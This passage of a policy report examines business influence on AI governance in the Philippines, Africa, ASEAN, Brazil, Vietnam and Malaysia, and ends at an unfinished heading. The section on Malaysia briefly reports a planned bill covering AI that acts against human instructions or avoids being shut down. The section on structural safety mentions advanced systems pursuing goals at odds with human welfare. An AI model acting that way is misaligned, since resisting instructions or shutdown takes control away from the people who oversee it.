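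In Congress, from mid-2025, legislators filed one Senate bill and at least five House bills, including House Bill 13, to create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. The council would have seats for a human rights advocate and a citizens' representative, according to *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. By the end of 2025, a single AI council was a familiar idea in Manila, and its known backers were mostly legislators and officials.

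### The planning department's framework

The planning department, DEPDev, took over the governance framework. On 29 April 2026 Balisacan told reporters that his department had already presented a version to Marcos and now had to write a more formal one (*Govt working on AI framework to boost economy*, The Manila Times, 2026). His undersecretary, Rosemarie Edillon, expected to finish within two months but said more consultations would come first because "the devil is in the details" (*Government targets AI governance framework in 2 months*, Desiderio, 2026).

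The draft's four policy directions were to protect national interests and sustainability, give innovators better access to data and infrastructure, put people first, and require privacy, security and accountability. It would apply to an AI system's whole life, from choosing the problem and collecting data to retiring the system. Edillon's department had identified cyberattacks, ethical problems, intellectual property disputes and the energy use of data centres as risks, according to BusinessMirror's *Governance framework on AI soon out–DepDev* (2026). Balisacan added that people could misuse AI, and he wanted to protect women and children in particular. He also favoured "small AI", meaning local tools for farming, schools and health, over relying only on large systems.

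Officials and companies agreed on much of this before PSAC made its proposal. Both wanted faster adoption, more skilled workers and better infrastructure. This makes business influence hard to detect, because a ministry that already shares a lobby's goals will produce similar documents with or without lobbying.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's paper for 2026, the year the Philippines chaired ASEAN, called for non-binding rules, and the Philippines did adopt its framework without a law. But Valenzuela had already recommended an executive order in 2025 as a stopgap because Congress had not yet passed a law, not to spare companies from regulation. The council's lobbying may have made the stopgap more attractive, but the idea can't have originated with the council.

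In April, DEPDev intended its framework to be the government's formal policy while the science and information technology departments continued to run AI programmes, according to the Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026). The article does not mention a new council. In June, Tupaz and colleagues noted that no law or executive order had yet put one institution in charge of AI.

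The June deadline passed. In September Balisacan said the framework was "already done, more or less" and needed only the president's final approval. He told reporters that Marcos had asked for changes to make it "more workable and flexible", according to Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*. The article doesn't mention a council either.

The reports don't mention the council, which leaves open the possibility that it came from PSAC. The framework was in draft by April, but the council may have been added between then and November, and PSAC made its proposal in the middle of that period. The reporters could also have left the council out as an administrative detail that would not interest their readers.

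### PSAC's proposal

PSAC's education and jobs group and its digital infrastructure group met Marcos at the palace on 5 August. Aboitiz, the convener's own conglomerate, published the fullest account, *PSAC Urges Whole-Of-Nation Action To Prepare Filipinos For The AI Era*. PSAC argued that the country had enough AI strategies but was slow to carry them out because several agencies shared the work and nobody coordinated it. It proposed a National AI Implementation Task Force to bring together government agencies, industry groups, universities and others.

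The task force would have three areas of work: education and training; technology, infrastructure and research; and "policy, governance, and demand generation". Demand generation is a marketing term for getting people to want a product. Pairing it with governance is odd, because the same group would write or advise on rules for AI while finding customers for it.

PSAC also asked the government to release 650 million pesos from a higher education fund for AI courses. According to Aboitiz's article, the money would go to courses in 2026, but Esguerra reports that the courses would begin the following year. Most of the proposal is about jobs and skills, and the threats it mentions are ones that workers, businesses and government should prepare for.

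Villanueva's digital infrastructure group had more to say about security, both using AI to detect cyberattacks and fraud and securing the AI systems themselves. It recommended that the government treat AI models, their training data and the data centres that host them as critical infrastructure. Presumably their owners could then act in an emergency without waiting for clearance, as PSAC wanted network owners to be able to do. Villanueva argued that governance had to evolve as quickly as the technology.

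### What the order created

The Executive Secretary, the president's most senior aide, chairs the new National Artificial Intelligence Council. The vice chair is the DEPDev secretary, the post Balisacan held while his department drafted the framework. The framework's four parts are ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources, according to Newsbytes.PH. The council will coordinate, facilitate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI programmes, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

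| | PSAC's proposal (5 August 2026) | Executive Order 131 (12 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Administrative order | Executive order |
| Body | National AI Implementation Task Force | National Artificial Intelligence Council |
| Who takes part | Agencies, industry groups, universities and others | An inter-agency council under the Executive Secretary |
| Main task | Carry out existing strategies | Coordinate and supervise a new framework and other government AI programmes |
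| Areas of work | Skills; technology and research; policy and demand generation | AI policy, coordination of regulation, institutions, capacity building |
| Treatment of risk | "Responsible adoption" | Ethics, standards and assurance, a risk-based toolkit |

The two bodies have the same basic purpose of stopping agencies from working separately. They differ most in who runs them. PSAC wanted industry groups to sit on the body alongside agencies. The order creates an inter-agency council, which normally means a council of government departments, and gives both leading posts to cabinet members. Companies could still take part through working groups or consultations, as they do in Malaysia. PSAC may not mind much, since the council reports to a president whom PSAC already advises.

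The difference in legal form is smaller but still matters a little. Philippine presidents use administrative orders for particular matters of government operations and executive orders for general or permanent rules. PSAC asked for machinery to carry out a plan, but Marcos adopted a policy and attached a body to it. This is closer to Valenzuela's 2025 recommendation of an order with a clause creating a council.

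The order also does more about risk than PSAC's task force would have. Risk-based systems usually apply stricter rules as the possible harm increases. Vietnam's 2026 AI law does this, according to Tupaz and colleagues, sorting AI systems by how severe their effects could be. How strict the Philippine toolkit will be depends on which systems it places in the higher categories and what agencies must then do. Congress would still have to pass a law to create new criminal penalties for companies.

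The best guide to the toolkit's purpose is the list of risks in DEPDev's April draft: cyberattacks, misuse, ethical problems, intellectual property and energy use. The draft predates PSAC's August proposal by more than three months, so the proposal can't be the source of these risks, although companies may have raised some of them in earlier consultations.

Claire Castro, the Palace press officer, said the order was meant to make sure AI was responsible, safe and ethical, with enough protection to keep the public's trust. She also said AI should benefit workers, businesses and communities and must not weaken Filipino hospitality (Docot, 2026, *Castro: AI must not erode Filipino hospitality*). Castro credited the policy to Marcos, who wanted a single direction for AI, though she would probably have done so whoever had suggested it.

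### Where civil society came in

Civil society groups had their clearest opportunities in Congress. On 26 May 2026 UP CIDS, a research centre at the University of the Philippines, held a forum on the AI regulation bill with legislators, academics, civil society advocates and industry experts. It drew 120 people online and 18 in person, and the organisers polled them on 14 questions. UP CIDS (2026) found that participants broadly agreed with the bill on several points, including risk-based classification, a right to an explanation and penalties that rise with the severity of the offence.

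The order's toolkit is also risk-based, so civil society and the Palace want something similar on that point. Business doesn't seem to object either, as industry experts were at the same forum. But the right to an explanation, the penalties, and the seats for a human rights advocate and a citizens' representative all depend on the bill. Marcos's order lets the government start without waiting for Congress, but it may also reduce the pressure to pass a law that would guarantee those groups a place.

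The Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, published a map of AI risks on 30 October 2026, based on two workshops with civil society organisations. Marcos signed the order 13 days later. His planning secretary had described the framework in September as more or less finished, so the map probably came too late to change it. Any overlap between the two most likely comes from earlier discussions, or from concerns that people worried about AI in the Philippines tend to share. The map may have more effect on how the council fills in the toolkit.

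PSAC made its case to the president in his palace, while the university forum discussed a bill still in Congress. This difference in access is better evidence that business had an advantage than the similarity between PSAC's task force and Marcos's council.

### What the sequence proves

PSAC did not originate the council or the framework. Valenzuela's recommendation and the bills for a council came before its proposal, and officials had been planning the framework since 2025. The most distinctive parts of PSAC's proposal, such as the place for industry groups and the work on demand generation, are missing from the order's leadership and from the headings of its framework, which weakens the claim that business wrote the order. "Enabling resources" could cover some of the same spending on skills and infrastructure, but the planning department had wanted that anyway.

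PSAC could have affected the timing. Marcos had known about the problem of scattered agencies for well over a year without creating a council. He created one 14 weeks after business leaders raised the problem with him directly. A president may act sooner when he hears the same advice from his officials, Congress and the heads of large companies. Alternatively, the council may have had to wait for the framework, which was already late. The Philippines was also chairing ASEAN that year, which gave the government another reason to want an AI policy in place.

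On 13 July 2026 Marcos signed Executive Order 119, which updated rules from 1964 on classifying government data, as Campued (2026) reports in *PBBM modernizes outdated gov't data classification framework*. PSAC's digital infrastructure group welcomed the order at a meeting with Marcos. According to Aboitiz's article on the meeting, the group said the order dealt with a long-standing gap in regulation and gave cloud providers, data centre operators and investors the certainty they needed. The order plainly suits companies, but the group praised it after Marcos had signed it, so the praise doesn't show whether companies had asked for it.

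None of this rules out business influence that began before August 2026. Industry was part of the 2025 think tank, the science department consulted companies on the national strategy, and DEPDev presented its framework to "various stakeholders" before finishing it. Companies may have had more effect in those meetings than in the one that made the news. The most useful evidence would be the changes that Marcos requested before September. He wanted a more flexible framework, which companies usually want too, but so might a planning secretary who hopes to use AI to speed up government. Comparing the April draft with the text that Marcos signed would show which safeguards, if any, became looser, and PSAC's written recommendations would show whether it had asked for those changes.

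## Who drafts the strategies and who contests the laws

A company can influence AI policy without a seat on a council by supplying the study a ministry relies on, commenting on a draft before the public sees it, or lobbying legislators while they amend a bill. Outsiders rarely see the first two happen. Lawmaking is easier to follow because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, which anyone can compare. The public record of Brazil's AI bill is unusually full.

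### How large firms gain power over policy

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, build on a model by the political scientist John Kingdon. In Kingdon's model, policymaking has separate streams of problems that worry people, solutions that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. Governments act when an event briefly brings the streams together, and people he called policy entrepreneurs wait for such moments to promote their preferred solutions. Khanal and colleagues add technology as a stream and treat the launch of ChatGPT as the event. A few large companies control the technology stream and are active in the others. They can release a product that worries people, tell officials how worried to be, and then propose rules, whereas a trade union can do only the last two.

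In Nairobi or Manila, companies probably have less reason to lobby because the market is smaller, but officials also have fewer colleagues who can check what a company tells them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes the same imbalance in general terms. Officials who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the answer.

Companies can also shape policy without approaching a government. Okolo and Raji note that industry produced 55% of notable AI models, and that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that other countries have to follow. A ministry that buys a foreign system also gets the supplier's decisions about testing and safeguards, whatever its national strategy recommends.

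Whether any of this amounts to regulatory capture depends on the definition. *Brainrot* (Goanta et al., 2026) counts any turn of regulation towards "specific groups", which need not be the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a 2006 review that gives a broad and a narrow definition. Under the broad one, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does, which would include a musicians' union asking for royalties. Under the narrow one, capture occurs when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow definition hardly ever applies in the three regions because few of their countries have an AI regulator.

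Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offer a more useful test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. Say what policy would serve the public, in a form that evidence could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry set out to cause the move and was effective enough to explain a good part of it.

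It is hard to show that an AI policy favours companies over the public, because people without any stake disagree about whether Kenya needs strict rules now or more AI first. A company asking for light rules might be right. Showing that companies changed a policy requires at least two versions of the text. Bills usually have several, but a government may publish a strategy only once, in its final form. The evidence for capture can therefore be strong for laws but will usually be weak for strategies, even if companies influence both equally.

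Goanta and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Deborah Stone, point out that defining a problem is a political act. If a company persuades a minister that the problem is slow adoption, the first draft will reflect that view, and critics will have no later change to object to.

### Who writes the strategies

Governments normally lead the drafting. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) follows the process in Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. Kenya set up an AI taskforce in 2018 to write a strategy and make the country a global AI hub. Its work fed into a digital master plan for 2022 to 2032. The taskforce's 2022 report recommended ethical guidelines, privacy safeguards, more training, and partnerships between government, universities and industry. In September 2023 President William Ruto told the ICT ministry to draft AI legislation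 that would make Kenya more competitive. The goal of becoming a hub was thus set before any company could have commented on a draft.

Mauritius set up an AI council after publishing a digital plan in 2018. Egypt gave responsibility for its strategy to its national council and put 318 million US dollars into digital transformation projects. Angola signed memoranda of understanding with the United Arab Emirates for its digital strategy, so a foreign state had a part in the work. Diallo and colleagues say much less about who wrote the text of the strategies or who paid for the drafting.

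Five strategies, including the one Kenya eventually published, give a better idea of the outside help.

| Strategy | Government lead | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (2023) | ICT ministry and utilities regulator | GIZ, The Future Society, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
| Ghana (draft, 2022) | Communications ministry | GIZ, The Future Society, Smart Africa |
| Kenya (2025) | ICT ministry | GIZ, European Union |
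| Nigeria (draft, 2024) | Communications ministry | Workshop of more than 100 AI experts, many of them Nigerians abroad |
| Chile (2021, revised 2024) | Science ministry | Expert committee, public consultation, UNESCO assessment before the revision |

GIZ, the German government's development agency, helped with three of the five strategies, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, helped with two. This shared help is one likely reason African strategies have similar headings. No technology company led the writing of any of the five, although companies took part in consultations, and the Rwandan centre's partner, the World Economic Forum, has large companies as members.

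Foreign aid agencies have their own interests. Germany and the EU would like other countries to adopt rules that resemble European ones. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU standards abroad, and report the criticism that these standards may not suit countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them. A strategy could therefore serve outsiders better than the public even if no company asked for it. Such a strategy would meet Goanta's definition of capture if the donor counts as a "specific group", but calling it industry capture would be odd because European rules are mostly stricter than American firms want.

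Technology companies tend to fund the work that follows an AI strategy, such as training. In 2024, when the ministry published its draft, Google's charitable arm announced 2.8 billion naira for AI training in Nigeria. Training is useful whoever pays for it, but it also gives a ministry a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This form of influence is slower than lobbying and harder to prove.

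Foundations work in a similar way to aid agencies. The Gates Foundation, for example, paid for the groundwork of the Africa AI Council. UNESCO instead gives governments a standard questionnaire on how ready they are to govern AI ethically, and Chile revised its policy after completing it. Writing the questions gives UNESCO some control over the answers, and it based them on its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which member states adopted. UNESCO's business council is separate from this exercise.

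Consultancies advise governments and sell to companies at the same time. In Malaysia, Boston Consulting Group has a place on the founding committee of AIM. There is also a smaller sign of access: in June 2026 the digital minister, Gobind, launched an Accenture report on AI adoption in the country's financial sector. Ministers launch many reports, so this is weak evidence of anything more than a good relationship.

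The Tony Blair Institute is hard to place in any of these groups. It is a non-profit that advises governments, often through staff who work alongside officials. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. In 2023 the institute published a case for a pan-African AI roadmap. Diallo and colleagues list the roadmap's seven subjects as data, infrastructure, education, workforce development, capital, collaboration, and governance and regulation. Most of these would increase demand for cloud services, but countries with poor internet access would ask for them anyway, so a match between the roadmap and a national strategy would be weak evidence of influence.

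Rankings of AI readiness are a less obvious channel of influence, since governments use them when they plan digital policy. Diallo and colleagues examined seven frameworks for judging how ready a country, region or company is for AI. One comes from the network equipment maker Cisco and has 49 indicators. Another, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, has 39 and covers 52 of the African Union's 55 members. The data can be poor. For example, the open data indicator in the Oxford Insights index gives a country zero if nobody has collected the figures, and its source covers only 23 African states.

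Mauritius placed first in Africa and 57th of 181 countries in the 2022 index, although Diallo and colleagues found that its data protection law neglects private firms. A ministry can therefore move up the ranking without regulating companies. The people who design rankings may not intend this, and Diallo and colleagues criticize the index for underrating African governments. One of their paper's two lead authors worked at Meta, an example of how company staff also write the literature that officials read.

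### The ASEAN guide

In October 2023 Reuters reported that a confidential draft of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics was circulating among technology companies for comment, and that Meta, IBM and Google had received it. Unlike the law the EU was then writing, the draft did not list unacceptable uses of AI. It also encouraged companies to consider cultural differences between countries. Executives told Reuters that they liked the lighter approach. ASEAN's digital ministers published the final guide in Singapore in February 2024.

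Under the guide, a company that develops or uses AI should follow seven principles: transparency, fairness, security and safety, reliability, human-centricity, privacy, and accountability. It should also put someone in charge of AI risk, test and monitor its systems, and tell customers when AI is involved. How much a human should supervise a decision depends on how likely and how severe the harm could be. For example, a song recommender can run alone, but a person should make the final decision on a medical diagnosis. Following the guide is voluntary, and it creates no inspector or penalty.

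Circulating the draft ASEAN guide to companies early gave them an advantage over everyone who had to wait. That is a reasonable objection, but it is not strong evidence of capture. The draft was already voluntary when the companies received it, so their comments can't have made it so, and ASEAN works by consensus and seldom binds its members. The guide also closely follows Singapore's framework for companies, on which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba had commented years earlier through the country's advisory council. If business influence mattered, it probably did so in Singapore, a rich country with a strong data regulator, and the rest of the region then inherited the result. In 2026 the US-ASEAN Business Council asked for non-binding regional principles, which in effect meant keeping the existing approach.

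### Brazil's AI bill

A commission of 18 jurists wrote the first version of Bill 2338, Brazil's AI bill. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed a short bill of general principles in 2021, but the Senate wanted something fuller and asked the commission to write it. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco filed the proposal in May 2023. According to *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington, the bill follows the EU's AI Act and combines human rights, risk management and transparency.

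A temporary Senate committee then revised the text, and its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, wrote each new version. The committee extended its deadline five times. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports, and the committee's text included 85 of them.

The main business lobby was the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which represents manufacturers and other industrial firms. CNI later presented its objections to the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, which published the slides. It argued that the bill covered too much, including low-risk systems and ones that never interact with people. It wanted clearer exceptions and a more precise definition of high risk, and it warned of lawsuits and greater dependence on foreign AI. Its examples included a robot that weeds fields, which is a fair point against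 a broad bill because such a robot is unlikely to violate anyone's rights.

Technology companies had their own representatives before the committee, and critics of the industry also had access to it. The Senado Federal listed five speakers for a hearing on self-regulation: a CNI lawyer, a vice president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a policy director from a Washington centre on information policy, a Brazilian lawyer and the director of a Rio technology institute. None represented a union or consumer group. At another hearing, the Senado Federal recorded speakers from the CUT union federation, the bar association, Reporters Without Borders and the digital rights coalition Direitos na Rede, along with the telecoms and IT trade associations.

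Private contacts are harder to document, but several people involved in the talks told Nucleo, a Brazilian news outlet that investigates technology, that large technology firms and their allies fought the rules on high-risk systems. The firms argued that the rules could hurt recommendation algorithms and limit free expression. Federal authorities had earlier investigated Google and Telegram for their campaigns against a disinformation bill. The government tried and failed to bring that bill to a vote in 2023 and 2024, according to Covington (2025).

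Most of the important changes came in the last two weeks before the Senate voted.

| Change to the bill, November–December 2024 | Who reportedly wanted it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Removed worker protections, including rules on mass layoffs and workers' part in impact assessments | CNI | Data Privacy Brasil |
| Exempted private non-commercial use, research and testing | Presented as a way to stimulate innovation | DataGuidance |
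| Dropped "large-scale" from the criteria for high risk | Unclear | DataGuidance |
| Took social media algorithms off the high-risk list | Technology companies | Tech Policy Press |
| Made preliminary assessments compulsory only for generative and general-purpose AI | Unclear | DataGuidance |
| Removed two references to the integrity of information | Opposition senators | Brasil de Fato |
| Kept payment for copyright holders | Artists | Data Privacy Brasil |

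The removal of worker protections comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* says that Gomes removed them in response to requests from CNI, so there is a text before, a text after and a named requester. The same organisation's *Nota publica sobre votacao do PL 2338* (2024) also provides a standard for the public interest by citing the Brazilian constitution, which promises workers protection against automation. However, Data Privacy Brasil is a digital rights group that campaigned on the bill and disliked the change. The evidence would be stronger if Gomes or CNI had described the request in the same way.

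The evidence on social media is more mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* attributes the carve-out to lobbying by the technology industry, and Nucleo's sources agree. But many right-wing senators saw rules on social media as censorship, independently of any lobbying. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing outlet, blamed an earlier failed committee vote on technology firms, CNI and the political right together. In another of its articles, a critic of the bill explains that Gomes's own supporters were pressing to remove the references to information integrity, and that the text could not move forward otherwise. A company and a senator can want the same amendment for different reasons, and here it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

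Nucleo reports that Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Rogério, a Bolsonaro ally whom sources described as a spokesperson for big tech, but said it had led to improvements. Gomes himself thought that allowing for the context in which people use a high-risk system would keep the law from going out of date. A list of dangerous uses drawn up in 2024 would indeed have aged quickly. But allowing for context also gives companies more room to argue that their own case is different. Brasil de Fato quotes a critic, Fernandes, complaining that some rules had become "good practices".

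In a preliminary assessment, a company works out how risky its AI system is before putting it on the market. DataGuidance (2024) reports that the committee's version of 5 December required this only for generative and general-purpose systems and made it an optional good practice for others. The change helped a factory with a specialised inspection system, while companies such as OpenAI and Google, which build general-purpose models, kept the duty. This result is easier to explain if the strongest lobby in Brasília was Brazilian industry, which mostly buys AI, than if it was foreign AI laboratories.

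The Senate's text places extra duties on developers of general-purpose and generative models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model commercially, they must test for foreseeable risks and document them, including any they could not remove. The text defines systemic risk by serious effects on fundamental rights, whereas the EU presumes it when training a model took more than a certain amount of computing power. The Brazilian definition is easier to explain to a judge, but regulators may struggle to tell in advance which models it covers.

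Brazil's Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. It still classed uses such as hiring, student admissions and border control as high-risk. Data Privacy Brasil had supported the committee's November report despite the losses for workers, because the report kept the risk-based approach and the basic rights. The group based its support on what it judged civil society could get, and it worried at the time that industry would weaken the bill further.

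Rights holders won more in Brazil's Senate. Industry tried and failed to delete the chapter on copyright, according to Data Privacy Brasil. Under the Senate's text, companies must pay copyright holders when they train AI on their work, with an exception for research by academic and other public institutions. The singer Marisa Monte had called for clear copyright rules, and other artists backed the demand. Senators are more likely to listen to a famous singer than to a policy researcher. Record companies and publishers also benefit, so the dispute was partly between two industries, and the one with more support among Brazilian voters won.

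The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. Covington expected the Chamber to debate it in 2025 and probably try to pass it that year. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Brasil 247, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Senators would have to consider any changes the deputies make. A week later Ribeiro asked for a separate bill on data centre incentives to be given priority, but he did not want those incentives added to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026).

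In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) criticized the delay for leaving companies without a legal framework while they had to adapt immediately to strict rules from the electoral court. In late August Ribeiro was still rapporteur and telling voters that Brazil could not miss its chance in the digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). As far as news reports show, the Chamber had still not voted by early December.

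Delay suits any company that would rather not pay for training data or assess its models, but that doesn't show that companies caused it. Motta's reasons are ordinary in an election year, and Startupi, a publication for start-ups, treated the delay as a problem for business.

### Vietnam's law and Malaysia's draft bill

Vietnam moved much faster than Brazil. The science ministry published a draft AI law in the autumn of 2025, the National Assembly passed it that December, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sets risk categories and includes measures to promote the industry. Companies whose systems were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Foreign business groups usually ask for long transition periods, but a government that wrote a law in a few months would also need them.

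In a one-party state like Vietnam, the important negotiations take place before a bill reaches the legislature. Companies that wanted changes had to persuade the ministry, and there were few public committee fights like Brazil's to show who asked for what. Business influence is therefore harder to see, but not necessarily smaller. Still, the speed of the process and the tight control over the text suggest that the state set the direction.

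Malaysia is somewhere in between. Its Digital Ministry is drafting an AI Governance Bill, which Gobind said in September 2026 he expected to bring to parliament by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). The bill would cover the whole life of an AI system and apply to its developers and the organisations that deploy it (The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026)). High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)).

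In late October, Gobind said the bill would deal with AI that acts against human instructions or avoids being shut down, as reported in Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. In November, the minister told parliament that the bill would include a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could spot patterns and tighten safeguards. The ministry was also working on crisis protocols, partly because children may become emotionally dependent on chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

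These announcements came after AI Malaysia Berhad, the state corporation chaired by a former airline executive, had said that governance should make innovation easier. The minister's statements do not show that business people on its board were steering the bill towards light rules, but those statements are only promises. The details that matter most to companies are which systems count as high-risk, who must report an incident and how soon. Ministries usually settle such details late, after consulting the firms concerned, and Gobind's plan to work through existing sectoral channels leaves many of them to other ministries.

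### Where business lost or others did the drafting

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate. It would create a new unit in the competition authority, Cade, to investigate large digital platforms, and Cade's tribunal could then impose special obligations on them. The deputies rejected four amendments that would have weakened the bill, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. One would have let Cade designate a company for special obligations only after a final conviction for breaking competition law. Another would have given Congress the last word on each designation.

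Party leaders had resisted the big tech bill, but Motta refused to postpone it again (RedeTV!'s *Líderes apontam resistência a PL das big techs* (2026)). The government had drafted it after collecting about 300 contributions from 72 participants. The final text provides for an advisory council of academics and non-governmental organisations. Its description includes no seats for business, which is rare for a technology council. Large platforms can still charge for making their services work with those of competitors, because the deputies rejected a left-wing party's attempt to prevent this.

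The same Chamber that held this vote had left the AI bill pending. Motta and the government could overcome resistance to a technology bill when they wanted to, which suggests that their priorities explain the AI bill's delay at least as much as lobbying does.

A smaller interest group, the professional association Robotics Society of Kenya, drew up Kenya's 2023 licensing bill, which would also establish an official society to promote ethical AI and robotics. Google and Microsoft had nothing to do with it. Economists have long suspected that professional licensing protects licence holders from competition, and the bill is closer to the textbook idea of capture than anything in the African strategies. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill was too narrow, lacked effective enforcement and could hold back innovation, so local technology firms would have good reason to oppose it.

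Nigeria's merged AI bill began as proposals from individual legislators. The proposal that Okolo and Raji examine most closely has penalties, rules on risk assessment and a list of ethical principles, but it doesn't sort AI systems by level of risk and lacks technical specifications. A company's lawyers would probably have written something more precise, with exceptions for the company's products. If the merged bill passes with the same gaps, officials will have to supply the missing definitions, and companies with technical staff will be well placed to offer them.

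## Which risks the strategies name

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares AI strategies from African governments. Every one presents AI as a source of economic growth, and nearly half contain little about risk. There seems to be no equivalent study of Southeast Asia or Latin America, so comparing the three regions means combining work by researchers who asked different questions.

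### How African governments present AI

Iluobe and Selvan used two sets of texts. One consists of 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten governments and the African Union. The other consists of the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, as they stood in mid-2026. The two researchers read every document in full and scored each strategy on four points:

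- **Tone:** enthusiastic if the government treats AI mainly as an opportunity, instrumental if it treats AI as a tool that needs managing, and cautious if it calls for restraint.
- **Development emphasis:** how strongly the government presents AI as a driver of economic change and better public services.
- **Safety:** how prominent ethics, governance and risk are.
- **Depth:** how specific the strategy is about who will carry it out, monitor it and enforce it.

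All 13 countries score high on development, and all but Mauritania have "substantive" depth. Only tone and safety separate one country from another.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
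| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | — |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | — |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | — |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | — |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |

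A dash means the set has no speeches from that country. Of the nine countries with both scores, four score lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scores higher. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". The strategies are the better guide, because the 35 statements come from eleven speakers, about three each, and a single speech on a different occasion could change a country's score.

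When African governments do discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy, which is not binding, has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories, although Iluobe and Selvan do not list the categories. The Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examined most closely would bind companies, but it has no risk levels.

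The Kenyan government's strategy lists data colonialism, labour displacement and platform power as problems for governance. Data colonialism is the idea that foreign companies collect a country's data as a raw material and keep most of the profit, much as colonial powers did with minerals. Platform power is the control that a few large technology companies have over services everyone else relies on. The use of these two terms suggests that pleasing those companies was not the government's only aim.

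Safety scores may also be linked to who helped write the strategies. GIZ, the German aid agency, helped with those of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, and all three countries score medium-high on safety. Three cases can't establish much, especially as the Ghanaian text that GIZ worked on was a 2022 draft that the government may since have replaced.

### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan divide AI risks into two kinds. Proximate safety covers harm from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, people spread altered audio clips and used social media bots, which worsened ethnic tensions. Structural safety covers harm that may grow as AI becomes more capable. A few companies or states could gain too much power, democracy and human oversight could weaken, and advanced systems could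 pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

A government can deal with much of the first kind of risk through its own laws and regulators and by pressing social media companies. It can't deal with the second kind alone, because the Kenyan and Senegalese parliaments, for example, don't control how American or Chinese companies train their models. The two kinds also interact, since widespread disinformation makes it harder for voters to hold leaders to account, which makes it easier for someone to concentrate power.

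The distinction is new, as its inventors acknowledge. They based it partly on a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who separated accidents and misuse from the risks that arise when AI changes incentives and the balance of power. They also cite Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone's warning that labels such as "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how soon a harm will come, how certain it is and how bad it would be. The new labels partly share this problem, since dependence on foreign suppliers fits the inventors' definition of a structural risk, yet they also say it is building up now.

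The African Union uses "structural" in another sense. According to Okolo and Raji, its continental strategy sorts risks into four groups. The structural group covers unemployment, which Iluobe and Selvan count as proximate, as well as intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI. The other groups are environmental risks such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water, system-level risks such as bias and poor data protection, and risks to African values such as misinformation, attacks on human rights and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

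### How far to trust the African scores

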